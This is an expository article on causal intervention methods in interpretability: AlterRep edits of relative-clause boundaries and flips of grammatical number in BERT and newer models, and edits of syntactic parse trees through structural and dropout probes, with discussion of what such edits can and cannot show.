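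## Flipping one feature: clause boundaries and grammatical number

In "the skater the officers love is happy", the words "the officers love" form a relative clause, a clause that modifies a noun. The main verb, "is", falls outside this clause and agrees with "skater", even though "officers" is closer. A model that follows English grammar therefore has to treat "is" as outside the clause.

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) edited BERT's hidden state for the verb so that it encoded the wrong side of the clause boundary. This raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points. A later study flipped the subject's number instead and reversed BERT's choice of verb form in most sentences. The boundary edit had a smaller effect but is probably better evidence about syntax,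 because it leaves both nouns unchanged and alters only which one the verb agrees with.

### How AlterRep moves a verb across the boundary

The method, AlterRep, starts like amnesic probing. Iterative null-space projection finds eight perpendicular directions, each of which belongs to a linear classifier that separates words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Erasure would delete whatever a hidden state contains along these directions. AlterRep keeps that content, but sets its sign and scales it up:

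$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i \qquad\qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a unit vector, and $h_N$ is the part of the hidden state that would remain after erasure. A positive score $w_i \cdot h$ means "inside". Because the unit vectors are perpendicular, classifier $i$ gives $h^{+}$ a score of $\alpha\,|w_i \cdot h|$. All eight classifiers therefore label $h^{+}$ "inside" and $h^{-}$ "outside", regardless of how they labeled the original hidden state.

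Suppose there is only one direction, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the verb's hidden state is (1, −2). Its score is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the classifier correctly places the verb outside the clause. The part along $w$ is (−0.6, −0.8), and the rest is (1.6, −1.2). With $\alpha = 4$, the value Ravfogel and colleagues used, the two edits are:

- "inside": (1.6, −1.2) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 2), with a score of 4
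- "outside": (1.6, −1.2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, −4.4), with a score of −4

With $\alpha = 1$, the "inside" edit would produce the exact mirror image of the state, and the "outside" edit would leave the state unchanged. With $\alpha = 4$, both edits push the state further, so even the "outside" edit moves a verb that was already on the correct side.

To find the directions, Ravfogel and colleagues generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause. The types differ in whether they contain "that", whether they are passive, and whether the modified noun is the clause's subject or object. They added sentences with nearly the same words but no relative clause. "Book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so a classifier cannot succeed just by recognising words. All the verbs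 were in the past tense, where forms like "liked" are the same in the singular and the plural, so the directions are unlikely to carry information about verb agreement.

### Predictions and results

Ravfogel and colleagues masked "is" or "are" in sentences such as "the skater the officers love [verb] happy". They edited the hidden state at the masked position in one layer, then ran the remaining layers. They measured the error probability, which is the wrong form's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are".

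If BERT uses the boundary as grammar requires, the "inside" edit should make the verb agree with "officers" more often, raising the error probability, and the "outside" edit should lower it. Neither edit should change the error probability in "the skater the officer loves [verb] happy", where both nouns are singular, or in "the officer [verb] nice", which has no relative clause.

Before any edit, BERT-base preferred the correct verb form in 95% of the sentences with attractors, and its error probability averaged 8%. The "inside" edit raised the error probability in layers 5 to 8 of 12, by at most 14 points (at layer 7), which still left most of the probability on the correct verb.

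The "outside" edit lowered the error probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6, which was within the margin of error. There was little room for improvement, so Ravfogel and colleagues looked separately at the sentences that BERT had got wrong. The same edit lowered the error probability on these sentences by up to 16 points, again at layer 6, and changed BERT's preference to the right verb in up to 30% of them. Some of that gain may come from how the sentences were selected, since almost any disturbance will correct a few answers in a set that contains only mistakes.

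The edit caused no significant change in sentences without attractors or in sentences without relative clauses. One control type, "the bankers knew the officer [verb] nice", has the verb in another kind of embedded clause. The edit had no effect there either, so the directions seem specific to relative clauses. Edits along ten random eight-dimensional subspaces caused very small changes in some cases, but without the predicted pattern.

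Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on sentences with other types, though less strongly. BERT's encoding of the boundary therefore seems partly shared across types and partly specific to each.

In BERT-large, the predicted changes appeared in layers 12 to 17 of 24. The results for smaller versions of BERT were less clear, because random edits affected them more. The versions with four or eight layers each had one or two layers where the "inside" edit raised errors more than a random edit did, while the two-layer version had none.

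The edits worked only in about four middle layers of BERT-base, but a linear probe distinguished words inside the clause from words outside it with over 90% accuracy at every layer above the initial word vectors. The boundary can therefore be decoded from many layers where the edits gave no evidence that BERT uses it.

### Where BERT uses grammatical number

The boundary only helps BERT choose a verb if the number of the right noun also reaches the verb's position. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, traced when this happens. They took sentences from Wikipedia, masked the verb and checked whether BERT gave more probability to the correct form ("goes") than to the wrong one ("go"), which no model can do reliably without information about number. They then erased that information, one layer at a time, from either the subject noun or the masked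 verb.

| Layer | Accuracy lost, number erased at the noun | Accuracy lost, number erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most one point, except at layer 0 (the word vectors before any context), where the drop was six points at the noun and three at the verb.

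Up to layer 6, BERT depends on the grammatical number encoded in the noun's hidden state, and from layer 10 it depends on the number encoded at the verb. Around layers 7 and 8, erasing number from either word does little harm, presumably because BERT already has more than one copy. A probe could find some information about number at the masked verb as early as layer 1, but erasing it there lowered performance by only one point. Later layers could still get the number from elsewhere in the sentence.

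Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention across ranges of layers. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they stopped the masked verb from attending to the noun, but by up to 40 when they stopped every word from doing so, with the largest drop from blocking layers 2 to 8. Much of the number information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

BERT also encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the verbs' number directions from the noun did not hurt performance, and neither did erasing the nouns' directions from the masked verb. This is a useful control, because an edit that simply damaged the hidden state should have hurt performance in both cases. It also means that a probe trained on nouns can find a real encoding of number without providing any information about the one BERT uses at the verb.

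### Reversing the subject's number

Erasure can show that BERT needs a noun's number, but not that the opposite number would produce the opposite verb. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this by reflecting hidden states across the number directions:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (b_j \cdot h)\, b_j$$

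The $b_j$ are perpendicular directions of length one, found by applying iterative null-space projection to the hidden states of singular and plural subjects. Setting $\alpha = 1$ erases number, and $\alpha = 2$ reverses the sign of each number coordinate. The strongest effects came from $\alpha = 5$ with eight directions. This setting multiplies each number coordinate by −4, which is as large as the flip in AlterRep with $\alpha = 4$.

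Hao and Linzen used the relative-clause sentences from the AlterRep study and compared BERT's probabilities for "is" and "are". BERT's accuracy should fall to about 50% if the edit only destroyed the number information, and towards zero if it made the states encode the opposite number.

At layer 8, editing every word lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%, while editing only the subject lowered it to 57.5%.

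The difference between the two edits comes largely from sentences with a second cue to the subject's number. In "the author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. In such sentences, editing the subject had no effect, either alone or together with the embedded verb. BERT must therefore have spread the number information to other positions. In "the author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the subject's number. Here editing the subject alone brought accuracy close to zero at every layer from 0 to 6.

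In layers 10 to 12, the edit at first had no effect. Hao and Linzen suspected that it failed because its directions came from subject nouns. When they repeated the edit at layer 12 with directions found from the hidden states of main verbs, accuracy fell to 7.6%. This agrees with Lasri and colleagues' finding that in the last layers, the model's predictions depend on the grammatical number encoded at the verb's position.

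The main results were similar in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points. The edit also had no effect on how well BERT predicted words other than nouns and verbs. Reflecting those words across eight random directions instead made BERT's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 52.8 times as high on average. This comparison may not be entirely fair, because words without grammatical number may have little content along the number directions, so the targeted edit would hardly move them. Still, BERT does not seem to need those directions to predict other words.

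Canby and colleagues applied AlterRep, a counterfactual method, to grammatical number and found it much more reliable than erasure. At BERT's last layer, it changed accuracy on their agreement task by nearly the maximum possible amount in most settings.

### A clause boundary and a word's number

The two edits test different things, so the 76-point drop in accuracy is not necessarily stronger evidence for syntax than the 14-point rise in error probability.

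The word "authors" is plural in any sentence, and its vector at layer 0 already encodes this. Flipping its grammatical number at that layer is much like typing "author" instead. If BERT then changes the verb, it must use the noun's number to choose the verb, and the encoding must be simple enough for a reflection to reverse. The result does not show how BERT picks out the right noun. The subject comes first in these test sentences, so a model that always matched the verb to the first noun would respond to the flip in the same way.

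Being inside a relative clause is a structural feature because it depends on how the words in a sentence are arranged, rather than on the word itself. The boundary edit does not change the hidden states of "skater" and "officers", so both nouns keep their number. If the verb then agrees with "officers" more often, the edit has affected how BERT chooses between the nouns. The edit should make no difference to a model that always used the first noun.

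The edit did not change the verb in sentences without attractors, which suggests that the boundary directions do not carry information about number.

Hao and Linzen take small effects like those of AlterRep as a sign that linear encodings influence BERT's predictions without determining them. That may be right for clause boundaries, but there are other reasons to expect a small effect. One is that Ravfogel and colleagues edited only the masked verb, so other words could still supply the correct boundary. Hao and Linzen's own effect at layer 8 shrank considerably when they edited a single position.

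The other reason is that BERT needs the boundary while it is selecting which noun's number to transfer to the verb. After the transfer, editing the boundary to put the verb inside the clause should change little. Lasri and colleagues place this transfer between layers 3 and 8, and the boundary edits worked in layers 5 to 8. The overlap suggests that timing matters, but no experiment here edited the boundary and tracked the number at the same time.

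### What a linear edit cannot show

AlterRep assumes that the two values of a feature lie on opposite sides of flat boundaries, so, like linear erasure, it can miss a non-linear encoding. Ravfogel and colleagues add that BERT's later layers, which are non-linear, may transform the edited state in ways a linear method cannot analyse. They therefore treat negative results with more caution than positive ones.

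A linear description seems a reasonable approximation for number. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* that linear erasure removes most of the information about a verb's number. There is less reason to assume that a linear description is a good approximation for clause boundaries.

An edit can also have no effect because its directions were learned from other words. Hao and Linzen's edits in the last layers had no effect with such directions, but caused an almost complete reversal with directions learned from verbs. The same problem may affect the boundary results, because Ravfogel and colleagues learned their directions from words throughout the sentence and applied them to a masked verb. Lasri and colleagues found that masked and visible verbs encode number along similar directions only from about layer 6. If the same is true of clause boundaries,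 the early edits may have failed because their directions did not fit the masked verb, and BERT could be using the boundary earlier than layer 5.

Large AlterRep edits also raised errors in the control sentences, more at $\alpha = 8$ than at 6, perhaps because the edited states were too unlike ordinary ones.

### Newer models

The experiments above on clause boundaries and number flips all used BERT. Studies from 2026 have repeated the number flip on later models, though these models date from 2024 or earlier.

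The closest replication is Schiffman's *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026), which tests six left-to-right models on 1,200 prompts such as "The key to the cabinets", in which the attractor always differs in number from the subject. For each model, Schiffman looked for directions along which the last word's hidden state both varies a lot and strongly affects the choice between "is" or "was" and "are" or "were", and found that one direction was enough.

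The scores below give the probability that a model favors a plural verb more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal.

| Model | Unedited | Only this direction kept | Direction removed | Direction flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
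| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

After "The key next to the cabinets", the flip lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Removing the direction gives scores well below the 0.5 that might be expected. Every attractor had the opposite number to the subject, so the rest of the hidden state probably favours the attractor. This would also explain why keeping only that direction improved agreement in all six models.

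The flip worked best late in each model, from layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1 to the final layer in GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2. It is not very surprising that one direction so close to the output controls the choice between "is" and "are", especially when the search selects for this effect. But Schiffman also found that flipping it during text generation produced errors with other verbs, such as "artificial intelligence have", so the direction seems to encode the number of the coming verb in general. Like Hao and Linzen's edit at layer 12, the flip shows little about how the model found the subject.

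Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, edited number in the subject noun's initial vector. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a short list of active features. They swapped one feature's value between the singular and plural versions of a sentence and measured how much of the gap in verb preference between the two versions this closed. In Llama-3.1-8B, when a relative clause stood between subject and verb, giving a singular subject the plural value of the strongest feature closed 69% of the gap, and the opposite swap closed 46%.

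The results for Gemma-2-2b were lopsided the other way, with 26% for making a singular subject plural and 56% for making a plural one singular. Nearly all the number features found in the initial vectors of the three models (the third was Pythia-70m) were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. The models seem to mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. A reflection, which treats singular and plural as mirror images, is therefore only roughly right for these models.

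When Solinsky and Pakhomov added one of their features to the last word before the main verb, Pythia-70m strongly favoured plural verbs. In unedited runs, however, the feature followed the number of the noun inside the relative clause, and they concluded that the model did not use it for agreement across such clauses. An edit can therefore change a prediction in the expected direction through a feature that the model does not normally use for that sentence, so researchers also need to check the feature's values in unedited runs.

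Recent evidence on structural features is scarcer. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) studied sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual position, as "what" does in "I know what the boy saw". Edits trained on single-clause versions also worked clearly above chance at the verb of an embedded clause in longer versions. They worked less well at the first verb, where only verbs that can introduce a clause, such as "say" or "know", are possible. This suggests that left-to-right models reuse some mechanisms for handling structure across clauses, much as BERT's boundary directions carried over between types of relative clause.

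That study did not change whether a verb counts as inside or outside a relative clause. No published work seems to have repeated that edit on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence that the clause boundary itself affects agreement still comes from BERT and its variants.

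## Rewriting the parse tree through a structural probe

The sentence "the woman saw the boy and the dog [verb] falling" can take either "was" or "were", depending on the parse. If the woman saw that both were falling, "the boy and the dog" is a plural subject and needs "were". If "the woman saw the boy" is a separate clause, "the dog" is the subject of a second clause and needs "was".

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, changed BERT's hidden states until a structural probe decoded one parse or the other, and BERT's probabilities shifted towards the verb that matched that parse. The same kind of edit hardly affected a version of BERT trained to answer questions. A 2022 follow-up used a different kind of probe, and edits made with it also changed the question-answering model's predictions.

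A parse edit changes the hidden states of all the words together so that the distances between them fit a different tree, whereas AlterRep, the method used in the clause-boundary experiments, changes one feature of one word.

### How to move a sentence to its other parse

The two parses of the example imply different tree distances. In the plural parse, "dog" depends on "boy", and "boy" is the subject of "falling". In the singular parse, "boy" is the object of "saw", and "dog" is the subject of "falling".

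| Pair | Links between them, plural parse | Links between them, singular parse |
|---|---|---|
| boy, dog | 1 | 3 |
| boy, falling | 1 | 2 |
| dog, falling | 2 | 1 |
| saw, boy | 2 | 1 |
| saw, dog | 3 | 2 |

When researchers train a structural probe, they adjust the probe and leave the hidden states alone. To make the edit, Tucker and colleagues did the reverse. They ran BERT up to some layer, held the trained probe fixed, and adjusted the hidden states by gradient descent until the probe's distances came close to those of the chosen parse:

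$$h' \leftarrow h' - \eta\, \nabla_{h'} L(f(h'), T)$$

Here $f$ is the probe, $T$ is the chosen tree, and $L$ measures how far the probe's output is from that tree. The edited states $h'$ start equal to the original states, and $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose each hidden state were a single number and the probe used it unchanged, with "boy" at 0 and "dog" at 1.7. The squared distance is 2.89, close to the 3 links between the words in the singular parse. The plural parse puts them 1 link apart, so the loss is 1.89. The gradient is 3.4 for "dog" and −3.4 for "boy". A step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves "dog" to 1.36 and "boy" to 0.34, and the squared distance falls to 1.04. The real procedure does this for all pairs of words at once, in a space of many dimensions, and stops after 5,000 steps in a row without improvement.

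The remaining layers then process the edited states as usual. Tucker and colleagues compared BERT's output after an edit towards one parse, after an edit towards the other parse, and without any edit.

They used two sets of ambiguous sentences. The coordination set has 243 sentences like the example above. The other set has 60 sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet [word] ran", where "the vet" can be the object of "scratched" or the subject of "ran". If the dog scratched the vet, "ran" still needs a subject, so the missing word should be a noun or pronoun like "she". If the vet ran, an adverb like "immediately" fits.

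Two of the four probes were linear, one for depth and one for distance, as in Hewitt and Manning's work. The other two were distance probes with two and three layers, which can also detect non-linear encodings. More complex probes are less risky here than in ordinary probing. A complex probe may work out the parse by itself, but if it does, there is no particular reason to expect an edit made through it to change BERT's predictions in the right direction.

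### Which edits changed the predictions

The distance probes shifted BERT's predictions in the expected direction on both sets, and those with several layers worked better than the linear one. These are the layers of BERT-large (which has 24) where the three-layer probe had a significant effect:

| Test set | Edit raises the matching words above their unedited probability | The two edits differ in the expected direction |
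|---|---|---|
| "Was" or "were" | Layers 6 to 14, and some others | Layers 4 to 21 |
| Adverb or noun | Layers 4 to 13 | Layers 5 to 19 |

The first column is for edits towards the plural parse and the adverb parse. The significance tests (at p < 0.01) were paired by sentence, so differences in vocabulary between sentences cannot explain the results.

The depth probe produced no consistent change, even though it predicted depth well on ordinary sentences and the two parses differ in depth. "Boy" is two links below "saw" in the plural parse and one link below it in the singular parse. Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT relies on a distance-based representation of syntax.

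For the question-answering model, they used sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", followed by a question about who had the telescope. Another set had a relative clause that could describe either two groups of people or only the second group. They measured the probability that the model's answer would start with the first noun phrase. The layer at which they inserted the edit affected this probability more than the choice of parse did, so the edits changed the model's behavior without directing it toward the chosen parse.

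Trees drawn from the edited states showed the intended structure, so the optimisation had not failed. Tucker and colleagues took the result as a sign that this model might not use the syntax the probes found, but not as proof. Agarwal and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that such effects are not robust across models or probes.

### When a hidden state stores the same syntax twice

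Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that an edit made through an accurate probe can miss the information the model uses. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers that are always equal, (1, 1) for the plural parse and (−1, −1) for the singular parse. A probe can predict the parse perfectly from the second number alone. An edit made through this probe changes (1, 1) to (1, −1), which the probe classifies as the singular parse. If the model uses only the first number, its prediction stays the same, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model does not use the parse.

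Tucker and colleagues tested whether BERT's hidden states have this kind of redundancy by splitting each state at layer 4 into two halves of 384 dimensions. They then estimated, in nats, how much information each half and the whole state contain about a word's depth in the parse tree. An estimate of 2.7 nats is enough information to identify one of about 15 equally likely values.

| Model | First half | Second half | Whole state |
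|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

If the halves carried separate information about depth, BERT's whole state would carry at least 4.8 nats. The estimate for the whole state is 2.7, so the halves share at least 2.1 nats if the estimates are accurate. The estimates come from a neural network trained to find a lower bound, and if that bound is looser for the whole state than for the halves, the overlap looks larger than it is.

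This is good evidence of redundancy, but not necessarily of two copies of a parse. A word's identity partly predicts its depth, since "the" is almost never the root of a tree. If both halves encode the word's identity, they share information about depth even if neither encodes a parse. The measurement also cannot show which copy a probe or a model uses.

The proposed remedy is the dropout probe, which sets a random selection of its inputs to zero in each training batch so that it cannot rely on any one copy. In the two-number example, suppose each number has a 50% chance of being dropped. A probe that reads only the second number has no information half the time, so its average squared error cannot fall below 0.5. Giving both numbers a weight of 2/3 reduces the error to 0.33, so training favours probes that read both.

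Dropout is off during the edit, so the gradient changes both numbers equally, for example from (1, 1) to (−0.75, −0.75), which makes the probe's output −1. A model that uses either number will now get the singular parse.

### What dropout probes changed

Tucker and colleagues repeated the experiments on the 12-layer BERT-base and on models fine-tuned from it. They used three-layer probes throughout and varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9. A rate of 0 gives the older kind of probe, so each comparison between probes uses the same model.

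In ordinary BERT, depth probes without dropout again had little or no effect on the choice between "was" and "were". With a dropout rate of 0.4, they shifted the choice in the expected direction. The conclusion that BERT relies on distance but not on depth therefore did not hold up. Dropout also strengthened the effect of the distance probes.

The question-answering model now responded as well. The effect was clearest for sentences like "I saw the men and the women were tall", with the question "Who was tall?" At layer 2, distance probes without dropout changed the probabilities by at most 2%, while probes with a dropout rate of 0.5 changed them by roughly 20%. The effects were smaller for relative clauses and for phrases like "with the telescope", the two constructions that had given the null result in 2021, so that result was reversed less completely than the 20% figure suggests.

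Without dropout, the distance probe also had a larger effect on this model when Tucker and colleagues trained it for 100 rounds instead of the 30 used in the earlier study. Dropout helped even though it made the probes worse at predicting trees, which is another sign that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a probe reads the directions a model uses.

They then tried to improve the question-answering model by giving it the correct parse. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", the singular "was" shows that the cabinet is green, whereas "were" would mean that the keys are. Editing the hidden states at layer 4 towards the correct parse raised the model's scores on 288 such prompts, and dropout usually increased the gain.

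The gains were modest. On the small validation set used to choose the layer, the best F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answer) at layer 4 was 75.8 with dropout and 73.4 without. Requiring the edit to match the target tree more closely lowered the layer 4 score from 75.8 to 67.2 at a dropout rate of 0.3. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the most heavily edited states no longer resemble those the model normally produces.

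Dropout did not change the result for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tucker and colleagues tested one model trained on a standard inference dataset and another trained on the same data plus HANS, a set of examples designed to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap. They asked both models whether sentences like "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" imply that the keys are green, and both always answered yes. No edit through a distance probe, at any dropout rate, shifted the probabilities by more than 1%.

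### Could the edit be an adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack uses gradient descent to find a small change to an input that makes a network give the wrong answer, although nothing relevant about the input has changed. For instance, an image classifier may call a panda a gibbon after invisible changes to the pixels. A parse edit uses much the same procedure on a probe, and a more flexible probe can be fooled in more ways. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make the related objection that powerful edits can damage other information, making it hard to tell whether the model responded to the property or to the damage.

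An edit that changes only the probe's output would most likely leave BERT's prediction unchanged, because the optimisation doesn't use that prediction. The objection that edits change only the probe's output therefore explains null results better than positive ones. In the 2021 question-answering experiment, the trees drawn from the edited states were weak evidence that the syntax had changed, because the edit was designed to make a probe produce those trees. A separately trained probe would have been a better test.

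Tucker and colleagues replied that their edits choose between valid readings of an ambiguous sentence, whereas an adversarial attack pushes a classifier towards a wrong answer. Using ambiguous sentences also rules out one trivial explanation. Forcing an impossible parse on a sentence might confuse BERT, and the confusion could look like sensitivity to syntax. In these sentences, both target trees are possible and either verb is grammatical.

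Comparing opposite edits is a stronger safeguard. Both edits start from the same hidden states and use the same probe and optimiser, so only the target tree differs. General damage might make "were" more likely, but it should do so after both edits. It cannot easily explain why the probability of "were" rises more after the edit towards the plural parse than after the edit towards the singular one.

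The edit may still work by changing something that usually accompanies the chosen tree. In ordinary text, a verb whose subject is two nouns joined by "and" is usually plural. A flexible probe may have learned to use the encoding of a plural verb as a clue that the nouns belong together. An edit towards the plural parse could then write "plural" directly into the hidden state of the missing verb, and BERT would predict "were" without using the tree.

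The adverb sentences make this less likely, because the same method works on them even though grammatical number plays no role. But they have a similar weakness, since the edit could write "adverb" into the missing word's state. A useful test would be to edit the state of every word except the missing one. If BERT still changed its prediction, the information would have to come from the structure of the surrounding words.

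Canby and colleagues tested how reliable edits of this type are. They used three standard attack algorithms to flip BERT's encoding of the subject's grammatical number through a non-linear probe, and limited how much each coordinate could change. At the last layer, the attacks had a completeness of 0.73 to 0.89, meaning that probes the attack had not targeted mostly predicted the new value. But the attacks also greatly changed the encoded number of the other noun, with a selectivity of only 0.37 to 0.40, compared with 0.72 for AlterRep.

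In layers 1 to 9, however, the attacks were more reliable than every other method in the comparison, including AlterRep, probably because BERT encodes number less linearly in these layers. Attacks at layer 4 were the most reliable edits overall. This is reassuring for the parse experiments, whose effects in BERT-base were also usually larger in the earlier layers. But flipping one noun's number is simpler than rewriting a tree, and the 2021 parse edits had no size limit.

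Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, recommend setting such a limit and testing how much damage the edit does. That would also help in comparing dropout probes with ordinary ones. Tucker and colleagues compared the two at the same probe loss, which does not guarantee that the hidden states moved by the same amount. A dropout probe reads more directions, so its edits may change more of what the model uses, including features that are only correlated with syntax. The gain from correct parses is evidence that the edits do more than damage the model, since damage rarely improves answers. But correlated features could still explain the gain, because an edit that linked "green" to "cabinet" in a non-syntactic way would also help.

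The positive results seem to be good evidence that BERT uses information closely tied to the choice of parse, but weaker evidence that this information takes the form of a tree of distances.

### When a null result would count

If a better probe could always turn a null result into a positive one, no experiment could refute the claim that a model uses syntax. Dropout probes do not always do this, since the inference models still gave null results with them. One of these null results is much more believable than the other because of a difference between the two models.

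The model without HANS training got 50% of 486 HANS examples right because it always answered that the second sentence follows from the first, even for pairs like "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". Its answers give no sign that it is sensitive to sentence structure, so editing its parses can reveal little. The model with HANS training got 99% right, so it must use some information beyond shared words, though this could be a set of shortcuts for the sentence patterns in HANS. Injecting correct parses did not significantly change its accuracy either. It may not use the parses, but there are other possible explanations, including that 99% accuracy left almost no room for improvement.

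A model that is nearly certain of its answer is also hard to move. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break down the effect of a small edit along a direction $v$ into three factors:

$$\text{effect} \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

$J$ describes how changes to the hidden state change the scores of the possible outputs, and $r$ marks the outputs that express the concept. The spreads $\sigma_p$ and the correlation are weighted by the model's current probabilities $p$. The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to this direction, the second measures how much the concept's probability can rise or fall, and the third measures whether the edit pushes towards the outputs that express the concept.

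For a single answer with probability $p$, the second factor is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when the model is undecided and 0.1 when it gives the answer a probability of 0.99. A change in the scores that moves a probability of 0.50 by 23 points moves one of 0.99 by less than 2. If the inference models were that certain, a shift of less than 1% would be weak evidence about syntax.

Shafran and Geva found that the output of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters was sensitive mainly to about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1% of the dimensions. These directions varied with context, and linear probes often pointed mostly outside them. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to the sensitive directions, the probes detected concepts only slightly less well, but steering with them worked 17% to 118% better, depending on the model. The 50 concepts they tested, such as expressions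 of trust, were not syntactic. Still, the result offers a second reason, besides redundancy, why an edit based on an accurate probe can have no effect.

Convincing evidence that a model does not use the parse would therefore have to meet three conditions. First, separately trained probes, including non-linear ones, should confirm that the edited states encode the new parse at every word and in later layers. Second, the same procedure should change the output of another model or on another task, as it did for question answering. Third, changing the hidden states must be able to change the model's output, which the experimenter can check by inserting hidden states from an unambiguous sentence, such as one where "that" after "saw" forces the plural reading.

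If the inserted states change the answer and the parse edit does not, the model uses some information about structure that the probe misses. If neither changes the answer but unrelated edits do, the best explanation is that this model does not use syntax for this type of sentence, though it may use it elsewhere.

### Edits on newer models

Three studies from 2026 apply related methods to more recent models. Each does only part of the experiment of rewriting a syntactic tree through a structural probe and then measuring word predictions.

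*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* tests 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It compares questions like "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" In a standard dependency tree, both questions have the same distance between "what" and the embedded subject ("he" or "him"), and between that subject and its verb. The questions differ in phase theory, part of Chomsky's Minimalist Program. In this theory, speakers build sentences in stages called phases, and a clause with a tensed verb, such as "he ate", involves an extra phase.

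Chen and Chin predicted that the extra phase would separate "what" from the embedded subject and draw the subject closer to its verb. To test this, they replaced the main verb's hidden state in an early layer, putting the state of a verb like "think" into a sentence with "expect", or the reverse, and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. They then used a structural probe on later layers to measure the two distances.

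Both distances moved in the predicted direction after both swaps in 8 of the 13 models, and after at least one swap in 11. The shifts were typically 0.2 to 0.6, compared with an average probe distance of about 2 to 3. Replacing a verb with another of the same type, such as "think" with "believe", shifted the distances by at most 0.17, and by at most 0.08 in 11 models.

The shifts are probably real, but their reported sizes are somewhat inflated because each is the largest significant value from up to three neighbouring layers. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from "what" moved in the wrong direction after both swaps.

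This intervention patches activations rather than editing the probe's subspace, and it measures the probe's output rather than the model's predictions. The results show that the main verb influences how later layers represent the embedded clause, in a way that standard dependency distances do not capture. Chen and Chin leave open whether that representation affects the words a model produces.

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, edited hidden states along a probe's directions. Their probe extends the structural probe by using the distance between two items to tell whether they are related, and the direction from one to the other to tell what the relation is. They applied it to relations described in text, such as which object is to the left of another, or who is whose mother. To make the edit, they mapped a relation's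 direction from the probe's space back into the model's space, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state of the correct answer.

In Llama-3-8B, this changed the probability of the correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers. The relations are semantic, not syntactic, so the result shows only that the geometry of such a probe can affect a recent model's output. The edit also acts directly on the answer's hidden state. Comparing edits in opposite directions controls for general damage, but an edit of the same length in a random direction would show how easily any change to that state affects the answer.

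The strongest recent evidence that editing a model's representation of sentence structure can control its output comes from a method that doesn't use a structural probe. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as sums of vectors that each represent a word in a particular role, such as "polite" as an adjective describing the object. To edit "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vectors for "polite" in that role and added those for "polite" describing the subject. The model should then respond as if the economists had been polite.

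When asked to change a sentence's tense, the model did so in 98% of cases for adjectives, 89% for prepositional phrases and 96% for relative clauses. Moving a relative clause from the object to the subject could also require one of the clause's verbs to change from singular to plural, so agreement followed the edited structure. Edits that moved words by linear position, regardless of sentence structure, had low success rates.

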